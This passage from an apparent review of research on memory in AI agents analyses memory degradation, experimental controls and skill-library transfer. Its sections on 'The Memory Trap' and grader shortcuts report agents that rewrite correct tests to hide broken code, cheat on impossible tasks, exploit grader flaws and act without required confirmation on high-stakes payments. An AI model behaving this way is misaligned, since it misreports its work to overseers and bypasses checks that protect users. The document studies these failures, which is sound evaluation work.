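Accumulated experience can also make an agent less capable. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a memory framework of the same name, found this in a baseline that stored lessons from every attempt, successful or not, and never merged or removed any. The baseline's performance improved at first, then declined and finally fell below that of the same agent without memory.

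Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found the same pattern in systems that do keep revising their lessons. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent using a method that turns past runs into reusable workflows succeeded on 64% of tasks after learning from 8 examples but 20% after 128, the same as the agent without memory. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the experiment ended at 100 updates.

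Their most striking result concerns 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, revising its memory after each one. After ten rounds it solved 52.6% of them. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after fifty rounds. (The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as 54%, but in the body that figure is the accuracy.)

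The starting score of 100% exaggerates the fall, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved. A larger repeat gives a better estimate. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least once without memory, its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten rounds. The standard deviation was about 5 points in each condition, so the loss of about 20 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

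Scores also declined with stronger models. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory freely while it worked through a long series of these puzzles. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 78% without memory, and with memory it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. The corresponding scores with DeepSeek V4 Pro were 28%, 40% and 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 ended at 48%, above its 40% without memory, although Zhang and colleagues describe every model as falling to its no-memory level or below. Comparing the last score with the best one also exaggerates the decline, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

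### Why the score falls

Context length alone is an unlikely cause, since accuracy changed by fewer than 4 points when Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens. The original experiences were also useful. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, up to 92% with records of past runs in its context, and 58–85% with lessons that established methods had extracted from runs.

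Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the updating causes the damage by giving GPT-5.4 the same experiences in the same order and restricting how it could change its memory.

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons (the default) | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
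| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6 |

They conclude that rewriting lessons in place is the most damaging single step, but in the table, forbidding it recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the default and the raw records. Hiding the earlier lessons as well recovered another 20, so more of the loss seems to come from the model reading its earlier lessons, including the mistaken ones, while it writes new ones. Even with both restrictions, the score was 6.6 points below the raw records, which suggests that writing a lesson loses information even the first time.

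The examples Zhang and colleagues examined suggest that the model makes three kinds of mistake. It merges experiences from different types of problem, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, and fits lessons too closely to the few cases it has seen.

Song and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their baseline. When the agent reflects on a single attempt, it may draw the wrong lesson and then retrieve that lesson repeatedly. It may also record its actions instead of the reasons for them, and its memory fills with duplicates and contradictions. To fix this, they compare several attempts at the same task before writing a lesson, then merge it with related ones.

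That seems to conflict with the finding that merging does harm. But Hippo leaves unrelated entries untouched and replaces an old entry by adding a new one and deleting the old one, which is closer to the third row of the table than to the first. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Hippo raised success on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, from 64.2% to 72.9%. So a growing memory doesn't always lower the score, and whether it does depends on how the scaffold manages the memory.

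Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, propose a feedback loop they call error reproduction. A faulty rule in memory leads the agent to take a wrong action, which goes into the record of that run. When the agent later draws lessons from its records, it may write the same faulty rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

The study ran agents through ten rounds of learning on three benchmarks with three base models, freezing the memory after each round and testing it on separate tasks. Agents that stored only records of past runs solved 53.5% of tasks on average, and storing rules as well lowered the average to 49.3%. Agents that stored only rules solved 49.0%. Agents without memory averaged about 41%, and those that stored both records and rules fell below that baseline in only one of the nine settings.

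Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of an agent that writes guidance for each task, one that stored the guidance for later and one that discarded it. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, the agent that discarded its guidance solved 54.7% of tasks, while the one that stored it solved 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% of an agent without memory. With Qwen3-Coder-Next the difference was much smaller, 96.0% against 92.7%.

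These results show that stored guidance did harm, but not that the feedback loop caused it. An agent might instead retrieve old guidance for tasks it doesn't suit. The researchers' direct evidence for the loop is that faulty earlier rules are associated with faulty later ones, which they acknowledge does not prove cause. Their preferred design keeps the records, so an error could still return through them.

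### Harmless lessons in the wrong place

Memory can also make behaviour worse even when every stored lesson was correct at the time. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents complete a harmless session, saved either the transcript or the agent's own note about it, and loaded that into a new session with a task the lesson did not apply to. In one set of experiments, users told the agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores such as deleting a scratch file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted without the necessary check in about 80% of simulated high-stakes tasks, such as approving a payment run, versus less than 1% without memory.

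A second set concerned software tests. The agent first repaired outdated tests for correct code, which is legitimate maintenance. It then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code it tested, such as a permission check, was broken. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. Liang and colleagues counted how often the agent instead changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect, which they call masking.

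They also ran the agents on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The table gives results after ten repair sessions. Runs that reached the 300-message limit count as honest in the second column and are excluded from the third.

| Model | Rise in cheating, all runs (points) | Cheating in finished runs, without and with notes (%) | Masking, without and with notes (%) |
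|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 60 → 60 | 11 → 78 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 30 → 49 | 3 → 82 |
| Opus 4.7 | 19 | 88 → 95 | 12 → 77 |
| Opus 4.8 | 45 | 60 → 95 | 5 → 41 |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 22 → 34 | 0 → 5 |

Liang and colleagues emphasise that the stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of all runs without memory and 74% with it, and within each family the newer model had the larger increase. But Fable 5, the strongest model tested, barely changed. Part of the rise for Opus 4.8 reflects more runs finishing within the message limit, and among finished runs, cheating rose less for Opus 4.7 than for Fable 5. The other experiments do not show the same ordering. Opus 4.8 masked fewer defects than the older models, and in the confirmation experiment it acted unsafely in about 16% of tasks with notes, far less often than Sonnet 4.6. The evidence supports a claim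 about four models on one benchmark and does not establish that memory is generally more dangerous in more capable models.

The right behaviour on these tasks does not depend on the memory, so if the agent does worse with memory than without it, the harm comes from applying a lesson beyond the situation it came from. Sonnet 5 masked 82% of defects when given its own notes but only 1% when given transcripts of the same sessions, so most of the harm came from how it had summarised the experience. On multi-step batches of confirmation tasks, however, transcripts sometimes did as much harm as notes.

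The experiments do not show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers scripted the sessions and chose tasks outside each lesson's scope. They also loaded the memory automatically, whereas a deployed agent might never retrieve the note.

The results also don't worsen steadily with experience. Sonnet 4.6 masked 52% of defects after one repair session and 99% after fifteen, but Opus 4.8 rose from 7% after one session to 41% after ten, then fell to 18% after fifteen. Each figure covers 600 test runs but only six separately written notes, so a few unusual notes could account for much of the change.

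An agent that has learned through its memories to edit failing tests may pass more of them than a fresh instance. If a developer measures capability by tests passed, comparing the agent with memory on and off would count that difference as a positive contribution from memory.

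## What else could explain the gap between an agent with memory and one without?

An agent with memory can outscore a fresh instance for reasons that have little to do with what it remembers. The memory software may make it work more methodically or let it attempt a task more often, and a stronger model may have written its notes. The agent may also have learned how the grader behaves instead of how to do the task. A plain on/off comparison cannot distinguish these causes from useful experience, so experimenters add a third configuration that contains the suspected cause but leaves out the remembered content, like a placebo group in a drug trial.

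### Memory software with an empty store

When the baseline agent has no memory software, as in the altk-evolve test, a further run with an empty store separates the software's contribution from that of the stored content. Let S⁺ be the scaffold with the memory software and S⁻ the same scaffold without it. Then

v(M, S⁺, L) − v(M, S⁻, ∅) = [v(M, S⁺, L) − v(M, S⁺, ∅)] + [v(M, S⁺, ∅) − v(M, S⁻, ∅)]

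The bracket that contains L measures the learned content, and the other measures the machinery that carries it.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* reports the empty-store test on its memory-control software, Recuris, with four models. While an agent works, Recuris keeps a list of the task's goals, marks a goal as done only when a tool's reply confirms it, and shows the agent a stored skill when the agent is about to change the database. Between rounds of tasks, a separate Meta-Agent reads the failed runs and edits a package that holds the skills and the rules for tracking goals, checking them and supplying skills. The test used simulated customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-Retail and compared the benchmark's own agent without Recuris, with Recuris and an empty starting package, and with Recuris and the evolved package. Each model attempted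 86 to 88 tasks, four times each.

| Base model | Without Recuris (%) | Empty package (%) | Difference (points) | 95% confidence interval | Tasks improved / worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.4 | 50.6 | +5.2 | −1.2 to +11.6 | 31 / 20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.8 | 77.6 | −0.3 | −5.1 to +4.8 | 23 / 29 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.8 | 78.2 | −0.6 | −5.8 to +4.7 | 21 / 25 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.1 | 61.9 | +0.9 | −4.9 to +7.0 | 27 / 26 |

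Adding the evolved package's score gives the full decomposition, in points:

| Base model | Total gain | From machinery | From learned content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +15.4 | +5.2 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.7 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.0 |

The developers conclude that the machinery on its own contributes "nothing measurable". They argue that two positive and two negative differences indicate no effect, rather than one too small for the test to detect. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-OSS-20B, where the best estimate of the machinery's effect is a third of the total gain and the top of its interval is three quarters of the gain. A split of tasks at least as uneven as 31 to 20 would occur by chance about one time in six, so the task count doesn't show whether there is an effect either.

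The average difference across the four models is +1.3 points. Treating the four results as independent gives an interval of roughly −1.5 to +4, so a large general benefit is unlikely, but a benefit of two or three points is plausible. The average could also hide a benefit that only weaker models receive, and GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest score without Recuris.

The empty-package score is also added in one column of the decomposition and subtracted in the other. If luck raised that score by three points, the machinery would look three points more valuable than it is, and the learned content three points less valuable. The developers measured this kind of luck by running the same empty package twice with another model, Doubao-2.0-Pro. The two averages matched, but the interval for their difference ran from −6.98 to +7.27.

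The paper's main results table lists 50.6%, 77.6% and 78.2% as the scores of GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B on their own. These match the scores with the empty package, so the table's gains for those models appear to be measured against the empty package rather than the model alone.

An empty store is a fair control only if the software runs the same steps when it has no skills to deliver. Recuris delivers a skill by holding back a database change the agent has drafted, showing the agent the skill and letting it redraft the change. With the empty package, Recuris never did this because it had no skills to deliver. The comparison therefore could not detect whether the chance to redraft a change helps regardless of the skill's content. A package of blank skills, delivered in the same way, would test that.

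Another experiment suggests that goal tracking contributed more to the gain than the stored skills did. With Doubao-2.0-Pro, the model whose failures the Meta-Agent had studied, the developers switched parts of an evolved package on and off over all 114 retail tasks. The agent solved 58.1% of the tasks without Recuris, 60.1% with the skills alone, 82.0% with goal tracking alone, and 83.6% with both. Among episodes that required a database change, the share that ended without one fell from 42% without Recuris to 16% with it.

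Goal tracking is hard to classify as machinery or learned content because the Meta-Agent can rewrite the tracking rules. With Doubao-2.0-Pro, the empty package scored only 54.1% on the 86 tasks that the Meta-Agent never saw, so the evolved rules seem to matter. But "evolved memory" here does not mean knowledge of past cases. When the developers removed different subsets of skills from one accepted package, the score never moved by more than 2.3 points. They infer that the skills duplicate one another, but the score would also barely change if the skills contributed little.

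### A more orderly way of working

Memory systems often make the agent structure its work so that the software can determine what to store and when to retrieve it, and that structure might help even without the memory. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. The agent labels each stage of its work as analysing, reproducing, editing or verifying and states its objective. The memory then returns the most similar lesson from an earlier stage of the same kind. In the structure-only control, the agent followed the same stages without reading or writing memory. The table gives the results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

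| Configuration | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Agent without memory | 52.2 |
| Staged workflow, no memory | 53.2 |
| Workflow, memory of raw records | 53.4 |
| Workflow, lessons from any kind of stage | 53.8 |
| Workflow, lessons from the same kind of stage | 56.1 |

The workflow added 1.0 point, or five issues, and the memory added another 2.9 points. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.72 points for the agent without memory and 1.33 for the full method. Shen and colleagues give no spread for the structure-only control. The workflow effect is therefore within the variation between runs, while the memory effect probably exceeds it.

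The control covered only one of the four models. Claude 4.0 Sonnet gained 2.3 points in total, and a workflow effect as large as the one measured in the control would account for nearly half of that.

The timing of the gain also suggests that it comes from the stored lessons rather than the workflow. The workflow is in place from the beginning, while the store starts empty and grows as the agent works through the issues in random order. In one run, the agent with memory was about one issue behind the agent without it over the first 200 issues, three ahead over the next 100, then nine and ten ahead over the last two groups of 100. Both agents faced the same issues, so differences between earlier and later issues cannot explain the trend, but it could be luck because this was a single run.

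### Extra text, relevant or not

Memory lengthens the prompt, and a longer prompt can change an agent's behaviour even when the added text is useless. The control is a store of equal length whose contents don't apply to the task. One way to build it is to shuffle the store, so that each task receives the notes retrieved for another task, in the same format and position. If L̃ is the shuffled store, the gap divides into two parts:

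v(M, S, L) − v(M, S, ∅) = [v(M, S, L) − v(M, S, L̃)] + [v(M, S, L̃) − v(M, S, ∅)]

The difference between L and L̃ is the value of having the right notes for the task. The difference between L̃ and an empty store is the value of having any notes. That value includes real help as well as any placebo effect, because a lesson such as "run the tests before finishing" helps with almost any programming task. Text of equal length from an unrelated field is a stricter control because it contains no such advice.

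Two of the ablations in the table above come close to this design but do not match the length of the text. When Shen and colleagues replaced the lessons with raw records of earlier stages, the agent solved 53.4% of issues. When they retrieved lessons without regard to the kind of stage, it solved 53.8%. Both versions used the staged workflow, which scored 53.2% alone, so either kind of memory added at most 0.6 points. This is evidence that not just any extra text would have produced the gain. But a badly matched lesson can also mislead the agent, which could cancel a small benefit from the added text.

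The Recuris developers varied the amount of skill text while keeping the skills identical. They put the whole library of ten skills in the prompt on every turn and let the model decide when to use them. This version solved 65.6% of retail tasks, compared with 83.6% when Recuris supplied one skill at the moment of a database change. More skill text went with a lower score, but the experiment also changed when the model received the text.

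### Extra attempts and extra tokens

An agent that learns from its failures usually gets another try, and trying again raises the score even if the agent has learned nothing. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in four independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. With p = 0.3, that is 76%.

The Recuris paper controls for the number of attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, a hidden test reported whether each attempt succeeded. After a failure, the Meta-Agent wrote a skill from the failed run and the agent tried again, up to four attempts in all. A control agent made the same number of attempts without any change to its memory.

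| Configuration | Attempts allowed | Tasks solved (of 87) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 1 | 30 |
| Starting memory | 1 | 28 |
| Starting memory, retries only | 4 | 51 |
| Memory updated after each failure | 4 | 53 |

Learning added only two tasks, or 2.3 points. It gained seven tasks and lost five, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.774). Two runs with the same starting memory differed by 5.7 points. Comparing the first and last rows would attribute 23 more tasks to learning, but retrying without learning gained the same number over a single attempt with the starting memory.

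Counting tasks solved within a budget is also a poor measure of learning, so the developers measured the success rate per attempt as well. It rose by 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +6.3. On one task they studied closely, the agent succeeded in 7 of 16 attempts with the starting memory and 15 of 16 with the updated memory. That is strong evidence for that task, but weak evidence for the other 86.

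Tokens are harder to equalise. The table shows what the retail agents used with Doubao-2.0-Pro.

| Configuration | Tasks solved (%) | Tokens in the first prompt | Tokens per episode | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 58.1 | 5,163 | 67,315 | 115,833 |
| Goal tracking only | 82.0 | 5,636 | 83,938 | 102,341 |
| All skills always in the prompt | 65.6 | 8,274 | 96,289 | 146,849 |
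| Full Recuris | 83.6 | 5,632 | 84,275 | 100,865 |

Full Recuris used 25% more tokens per episode than the agent alone, so the comparison was not equal in computing effort. More tokens did not buy a higher score by themselves, since the version with all its skills in the prompt used the most and scored 18 points below full Recuris. (The paper says that this version's first prompt was 3,111 tokens longer than that of Recuris. In the table, 3,111 is the difference from the agent alone, and the difference from Recuris is 2,642.)

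Part of the extra token use also results from success, because an agent that carries out a refund uses more tokens than one that stops after promising it. Experimenters should therefore give both agents the same limit rather than try to match their actual use. Shen and colleagues did this by counting the steps spent extracting lessons toward each issue's step limit.

### Help from a stronger model

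Memory can also carry ability from one model to another. In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate memory agent runs beside the agent doing the task. At fixed intervals it updates notes about the task and decides whether to send a reminder, for example about a requirement the working agent has forgotten. These notes last for a single task, so they are not learned state, but whenever one model writes notes that another reads, some of the gain may come from the ability of the model that wrote them.

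The success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the task and Claude Opus 4.6 kept the notes. On τ²-Bench, which includes the retail tasks, it rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. When Opus 4.6 did both jobs, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 points. The smaller gains could mean that Sonnet had benefited from Opus's greater ability, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a stronger agent forgets less and needs fewer reminders. Having Sonnet 4.5 keep its own notes would distinguish between these explanations.

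Wu and colleagues tested a configuration in which the working agent received advice without maintained notes, and selective reminders outperformed it. They also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to keep the notes, and its benefit partly carried over to Terminal-Bench. Both findings suggest that the notes add something beyond advice from a better model.

Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by having the same model solve the issues and write the lessons. In Recuris, the first Meta-Agent ran on Claude Code and wrote packages for Doubao-2.0-Pro. When the developers rebuilt the Meta-Agent on DeepSeek Harness, another agent framework, its package scored within 1.5 points of the original. The developers conclude that the evidence in the failed runs determines what Recuris learns. A more direct test would be to have a Meta-Agent write a package from the customer-service rules alone.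 If that package worked equally well, the gain would come from the Meta-Agent's own knowledge and not from the failed runs.

### Learning the grader instead of the task

The controls so far all use the same grader as the experiment they check, so none of them can detect an agent that has learned to exploit that grader. Suppose the grader cannot read spreadsheet formulas, and the agent has saved a note to write plain numbers instead. The agent scores higher with the note than without it. Controls that use an empty store, a shuffled store or an equal number of attempts would all confirm that the note caused the gain, but the gain would disappear with a grader that could read formulas.

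Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, audited large reported gains on twelve benchmarks with three models. The gains came from prompts and skill documents that automatic methods had improved over many rounds. The researchers got some of these texts from the developers of two such methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, and produced others themselves. For each benchmark, an AI agent searched the texts for instructions that could explain the gain. The researchers checked the candidates by hand, wrote the most likely one as a single rule and added it to the original agent. In the 27 model-benchmark pairs with a reported gain above 3 points, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

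They then fixed the evaluation of the eight benchmarks where they had found a shortcut, and rescored the same prompts and skills. The median gain across the 22 combinations tested fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows selected results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Reported gain | Gain from one rule | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Grader treats formulas as empty cells | +38.4 | +39.9 | +5.9 |
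| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Grader accepts only a bare integer | +39.5 | +57.8 | +2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One answer option is always correct when it appears | +36.8 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA (questions on documents) | Instruction to give a bare value is missing | +21.1 | +21.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | Grader rejects correct answers worded differently | +6.7 | +12.6 | +5.5 |

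LiveMathematicianBench questions ask for the strongest statement that can be proved. In 85 of them, one option is that a stronger result exists, and that option is always correct. A model that always chooses it gets 46 of the 106 test questions right without doing any mathematics. A single sentence recommending this option did not fully reproduce the gain, because GPT-5.6 Luna followed it on only 27% of the relevant questions. With the evolved skill, which explained why the option was likely to be right and made it the default, the model chose it 92% of the time.

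Some gains remained after the repair. On HotpotQA, GEPA had improved how the agent searched for supporting articles, and all three models kept gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points. The gain on SpreadsheetBench is less convincing because the repaired grader still cannot evaluate some functions and so rewards plain numbers.

The one-rule test does not prove by itself that a gain is spurious. On PUPA, which tests whether an agent keeps private details out of outside requests, one sentence telling the agent not to copy such details recovered the whole gain. The researchers found no shortcut there, so the sentence was useful guidance. Because they chose each rule after reading the improved texts, the test shows that one rule is enough to obtain the gain, but not that the texts contained nothing else of value. The repair is better evidence of a shortcut, though for several benchmarks it relies on two AI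 judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were also among the models tested.

The audit mostly covers prompts and skills, and it does not show how often agents' own notes contain shortcuts. On SpreadsheetBench with the repaired grader, ReasoningBank, the only method in the study that builds a store of memories, scored within 1.5 points of the agent without it for all six models, so there was almost no gain to explain.

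A defect in the baseline agent can also inflate a gain. In tests by Zeng and colleagues on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, methods that rewrite an agent's scaffold gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent kept only the last two steps of its history, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. A memory system tested on the same agent could show a gain because it makes up for the short history, which is a reason to repair the baseline before measuring memory.

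### Answers that reach the notes

If the agent is tested on the same tasks it learned from, its notes can contain the answers. The usual control is to use held-out tasks, as in the AppWorld test of altk-evolve.

The Recuris developers divided the 114 retail tasks before any run. The Meta-Agent read failures from 16 tasks, and the software used 12 more to accept or reject each edit. On the 86 tasks left for the final test, nearly all the packages beat the empty one by 9.0 to 17.4 points with Doubao-2.0-Pro.

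However, the paper's prominent results for newer models cover all 114 tasks, including a rise from 58.3% to 76.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 72.4% to 87.9% for Claude Opus 5. A quarter of those tasks shaped the package. With Doubao-2.0-Pro, the gain over the agent without Recuris on all 114 tasks was 25.4 points, larger than any of the held-out gains. The two sets of figures have different baselines, so the difference doesn't measure how much the overlap raised the scores, but reporting scores on only the 86 held-out tasks would have avoided this problem.

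On SkillFlow, a benchmark of office tasks in 20 families with shared procedures, the developers had no held-out tasks. They chose a skill template for each family using the same tasks they then scored. In one family, the standard template solved none of the eight tasks and the chosen one solved seven. They acknowledge that this does not show generalisation to new tasks. Their only other evidence is that the templates also helped models that weren't used to choose them, but those models were tested on the same tasks.

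The Terminal-Bench experiment reused tasks on purpose, so the developers restricted what could reach the notes. The Meta-Agent saw only the instructions, the failed run and one bit marking it as failed, not the tests or the expected output. A later audit found no values specific to one task in the 93 skills the Meta-Agent wrote.

Leaked answers do not always raise the score. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's score fell on its own test puzzles. The base model may also know the answers already. When Zeng and colleagues removed all the search results from SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark that supplies them, the scores of three models changed by at most 2.3 points. On a memory benchmark with that property, an agent without memory would do just as well, so the scores could not show whether memory works.

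### Damage caused by the removal

The gap can also be large because removing memory itself harms the agent, for example when leftover instructions tell it to read notes it can no longer access. In an extreme case, the retrieval gate in PAST-Bench widened the gap by lowering the score without memory access.

Experimenters can test for such damage by comparing an agent whose memory store is empty with one that lacks both the memory software and every instruction that mentions it. If the agent with the empty store scores lower, the leftover instructions are doing harm. The Recuris comparison of the agent alone with the empty package found little damage, and the intervals for the four models rule out a loss of more than about 6 points. That result applies to lightweight memory software with nothing stored, and a scaffold that requires the agent to consult its notes could behave differently.

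Damage from an ablation is harder to detect when other components depend on the one removed. The Recuris developers removed parts of the goal tracking one at a time. Removing the status board, which shows the agent its open goals, lowered the score on retail tasks by 17.3 points. On a related set of airline tasks, removing the board had no measurable effect, but removing the review of drafted database changes lowered the score by 13.5 points. The retail loss could mean that the board contributes 17.3 points or that the remaining rules fail without it.

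One check for removal damage is to add the component alone to the basic agent, remove it from the full system, and compare the changes in score. If the two changes differ in size, the cause could be removal damage or a real dependence between components. Adding goal tracking as a whole raised the score on the retail tasks by 23.9 points, and removing it lowered the score by 23.5, so removal damage is unlikely there. For the status board, the developers report only the removal result.

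An agent can also run without its memory by accident, as happened in the early evaluation of CUGA. One Recuris package from the Meta-Agent's fourth round scored only 3.8 points above the empty package, as if learning had stalled. A faulty connection had kept it from supplying memory. The software's logs showed that it supplied none on any of the 86 test tasks, whereas an earlier package in the same series had supplied memory 18.5 times per episode.

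The table lists the control for each rival explanation and the questions that the experiments above leave open.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory machinery | Same software, empty store | No clear effect for four models, but up to 11.6 points possible for GPT-OSS-20B | Whether interrupting the agent with a blank skill helps |
| Orderly workflow | Same stages, no memory | +1.0 of a 3.9-point gain | The other three models |
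| Any added text | Irrelevant or shuffled notes of equal length | Poorly matched notes added at most 0.6 points | Notes matched for length |
| Extra attempts | Same number of retries, memory unchanged | Learning added 2.3 points, within the noise | Whether a small gain per attempt is real |
| Stronger model writes the notes | Same model writes and reads them | Subtask memory still gained 2.3 to 6.8 points | Whether Recuris packages need the failed runs |
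| Grader shortcut | One rule alone, then a repaired grader | Median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points | How often agents' own notes contain shortcuts |
| Leaked answers | Separate learning and test tasks | Recuris kept gains of 9.0 to 17.4 points | Gains of the newest models on held-out tasks alone |
| Removal damage | Empty store compared with no memory software | No loss above about 6 points | Scaffolds that require the agent to consult its notes |

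## What does freezing a skill library and giving it to another model show?

The controls described so far mostly keep one base model and change its memory. Giving the same library to a second model tests whether the gain depends on the model that wrote it. If the agent improved because its skill library holds good procedures, the second model should also benefit, but the gain should disappear if the library only suits the way the first model works.

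### Running the transfer

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of this design. In the GRASP method, an agent turns its failures into a small library of written instructions, or skills. During learning, one model both attempts the tasks and writes the skills. The experimenters then freeze the version of the library that scored best on that model's validation tasks. A second model attempts the test tasks with this library, with no further training and no changes to the library or to how the software retrieves skills.

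The comparison needs four scores. Let M₁ be the model that wrote the library L₁, and M₂ the model that borrows it:

Writer's gain: G₁ = v(M₁, S, L₁) − v(M₁, S, ∅)

Borrower's gain: G₂ = v(M₂, S, L₁) − v(M₂, S, ∅)

The baseline for G₂ is the borrower's own score without skills, because the two models would differ even with no library at all.

If G₂ is positive, something in the library's text or code raises the score, and the gain does not depend entirely on the weights of the model that wrote the library. That doesn't prove that the model learned this content from experience, since the content may already have been in its weights.

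A result of zero is harder to interpret. The borrowing model may already know the procedures, fail to follow them, or never call them. The library may also have been useless to the model that wrote it. G₁ tests this last possibility, and logs of skill calls show whether the borrower used the library.

A negative result means the library interferes with the borrower's work. Its content may still be correct but in a form this model handles badly. If G₁ and G₂ are both positive but differ in size, part of the gain depends on an interaction between model and library.

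### Small models with GPT-4o's library

In *SKILL-DISCO*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a skill library from its successful runs. Their method finds patterns of action that recur across runs and compiles each into a short program that the agent can call. One pattern is a loop that visits locations in turn, opens any that are closed and stops when it finds the object. GPT-4o produced five skills from the household tasks in ALFWorld and 20 from the web tasks in WebArena. Six models then used these libraries on tasks that had not been used to write them, 134 in ALFWorld and 406 in WebArena.

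| Model | ALFWorld, without → with (%) | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed (%) | WebArena, without → with (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2 → 91.0 | +29.8 | 77 | 10.1 → 18.7 | +8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5 → 98.5 | +44.0 | 97 | 21.2 → 23.9 | +2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 → 94.8 | +23.2 | 82 | 18.0 → 18.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0 → 98.5 | +7.5 | 83 | 32.5 → 37.0 | +4.5 |
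| GPT-5-mini | 91.8 → 98.5 | +6.7 | 82 | 32.5 → 33.7 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o (writer) | 96.3 → 99.3 | +3.0 | 80 | 23.9 → 29.1 | +5.2 |

Guo and colleagues report that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 80.8% relative to its starting score, which is a gain of 44 percentage points. They also emphasise that its 98.5% beats GPT-4o's 96.3%, but GPT-4o scored 96.3% without the library. With it, GPT-4o solved 133 of the 134 tasks and the Qwen model solved 132.

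Much of this gain comes from code that runs outside the model. On ALFWorld, one skill call replaced 5.6 basic actions on average and up to 33. The small model had to choose the right program and name the object, and the program did the searching, which is close to giving the model a better tool. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the skills as written procedures instead of programs, it solved 97.0% of tasks, only one task more than without skills, but it had almost no room to improve. Giving the written version to the 9B model would show whether it can follow the procedure itself.

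### Why weaker models often gain most

Weaker models gained most on ALFWorld, largely because they had more failures to fix. GPT-4o failed only five tasks without the library, so it could not have gained more than 3.7 points. With the library, five of the six models failed 77% to 83% fewer tasks, so it was about equally effective for those five. On WebArena, where no model came near the maximum score, there is no clear relationship between a model's strength and its gain. The weakest model gained most, but GPT-4o-mini gained nothing, and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat both gained more than the 9B model.

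A weaker model may also lack a procedure that a stronger one would work out during the task. That would fit the finding in *REM* that memory lowered the results of the strongest models. But a model has to be capable enough to follow the instructions, so the weakest models may not benefit.

*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) compared models with similar starting scores. Its method writes a correction after each failed task, tests it by having the agent repeat the task, and merges corrections only if the merged skill still solves every task they came from. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote a library for tasks that included airline rules, basketball salary rules, logic puzzles and ciphers. On those four, it averaged 51.8% without the library and gained 26.2 points with it. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B averaged 49.0% without skills and gained almost the same amount, 26.3 points, with the larger model's library.

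### Does a better model write a better library?

Moll and colleagues tested every combination of three writers and three users on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated electronic health record system. Each cell below gives accuracy (%) on task types seen during learning, then on types not seen.

| Library written by | Used by gpt-oss-120b | Used by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Used by GPT-5.4 |
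|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 40.6 / 8.7 | 54.2 / 18.1 | 45.1 / 1.7 |
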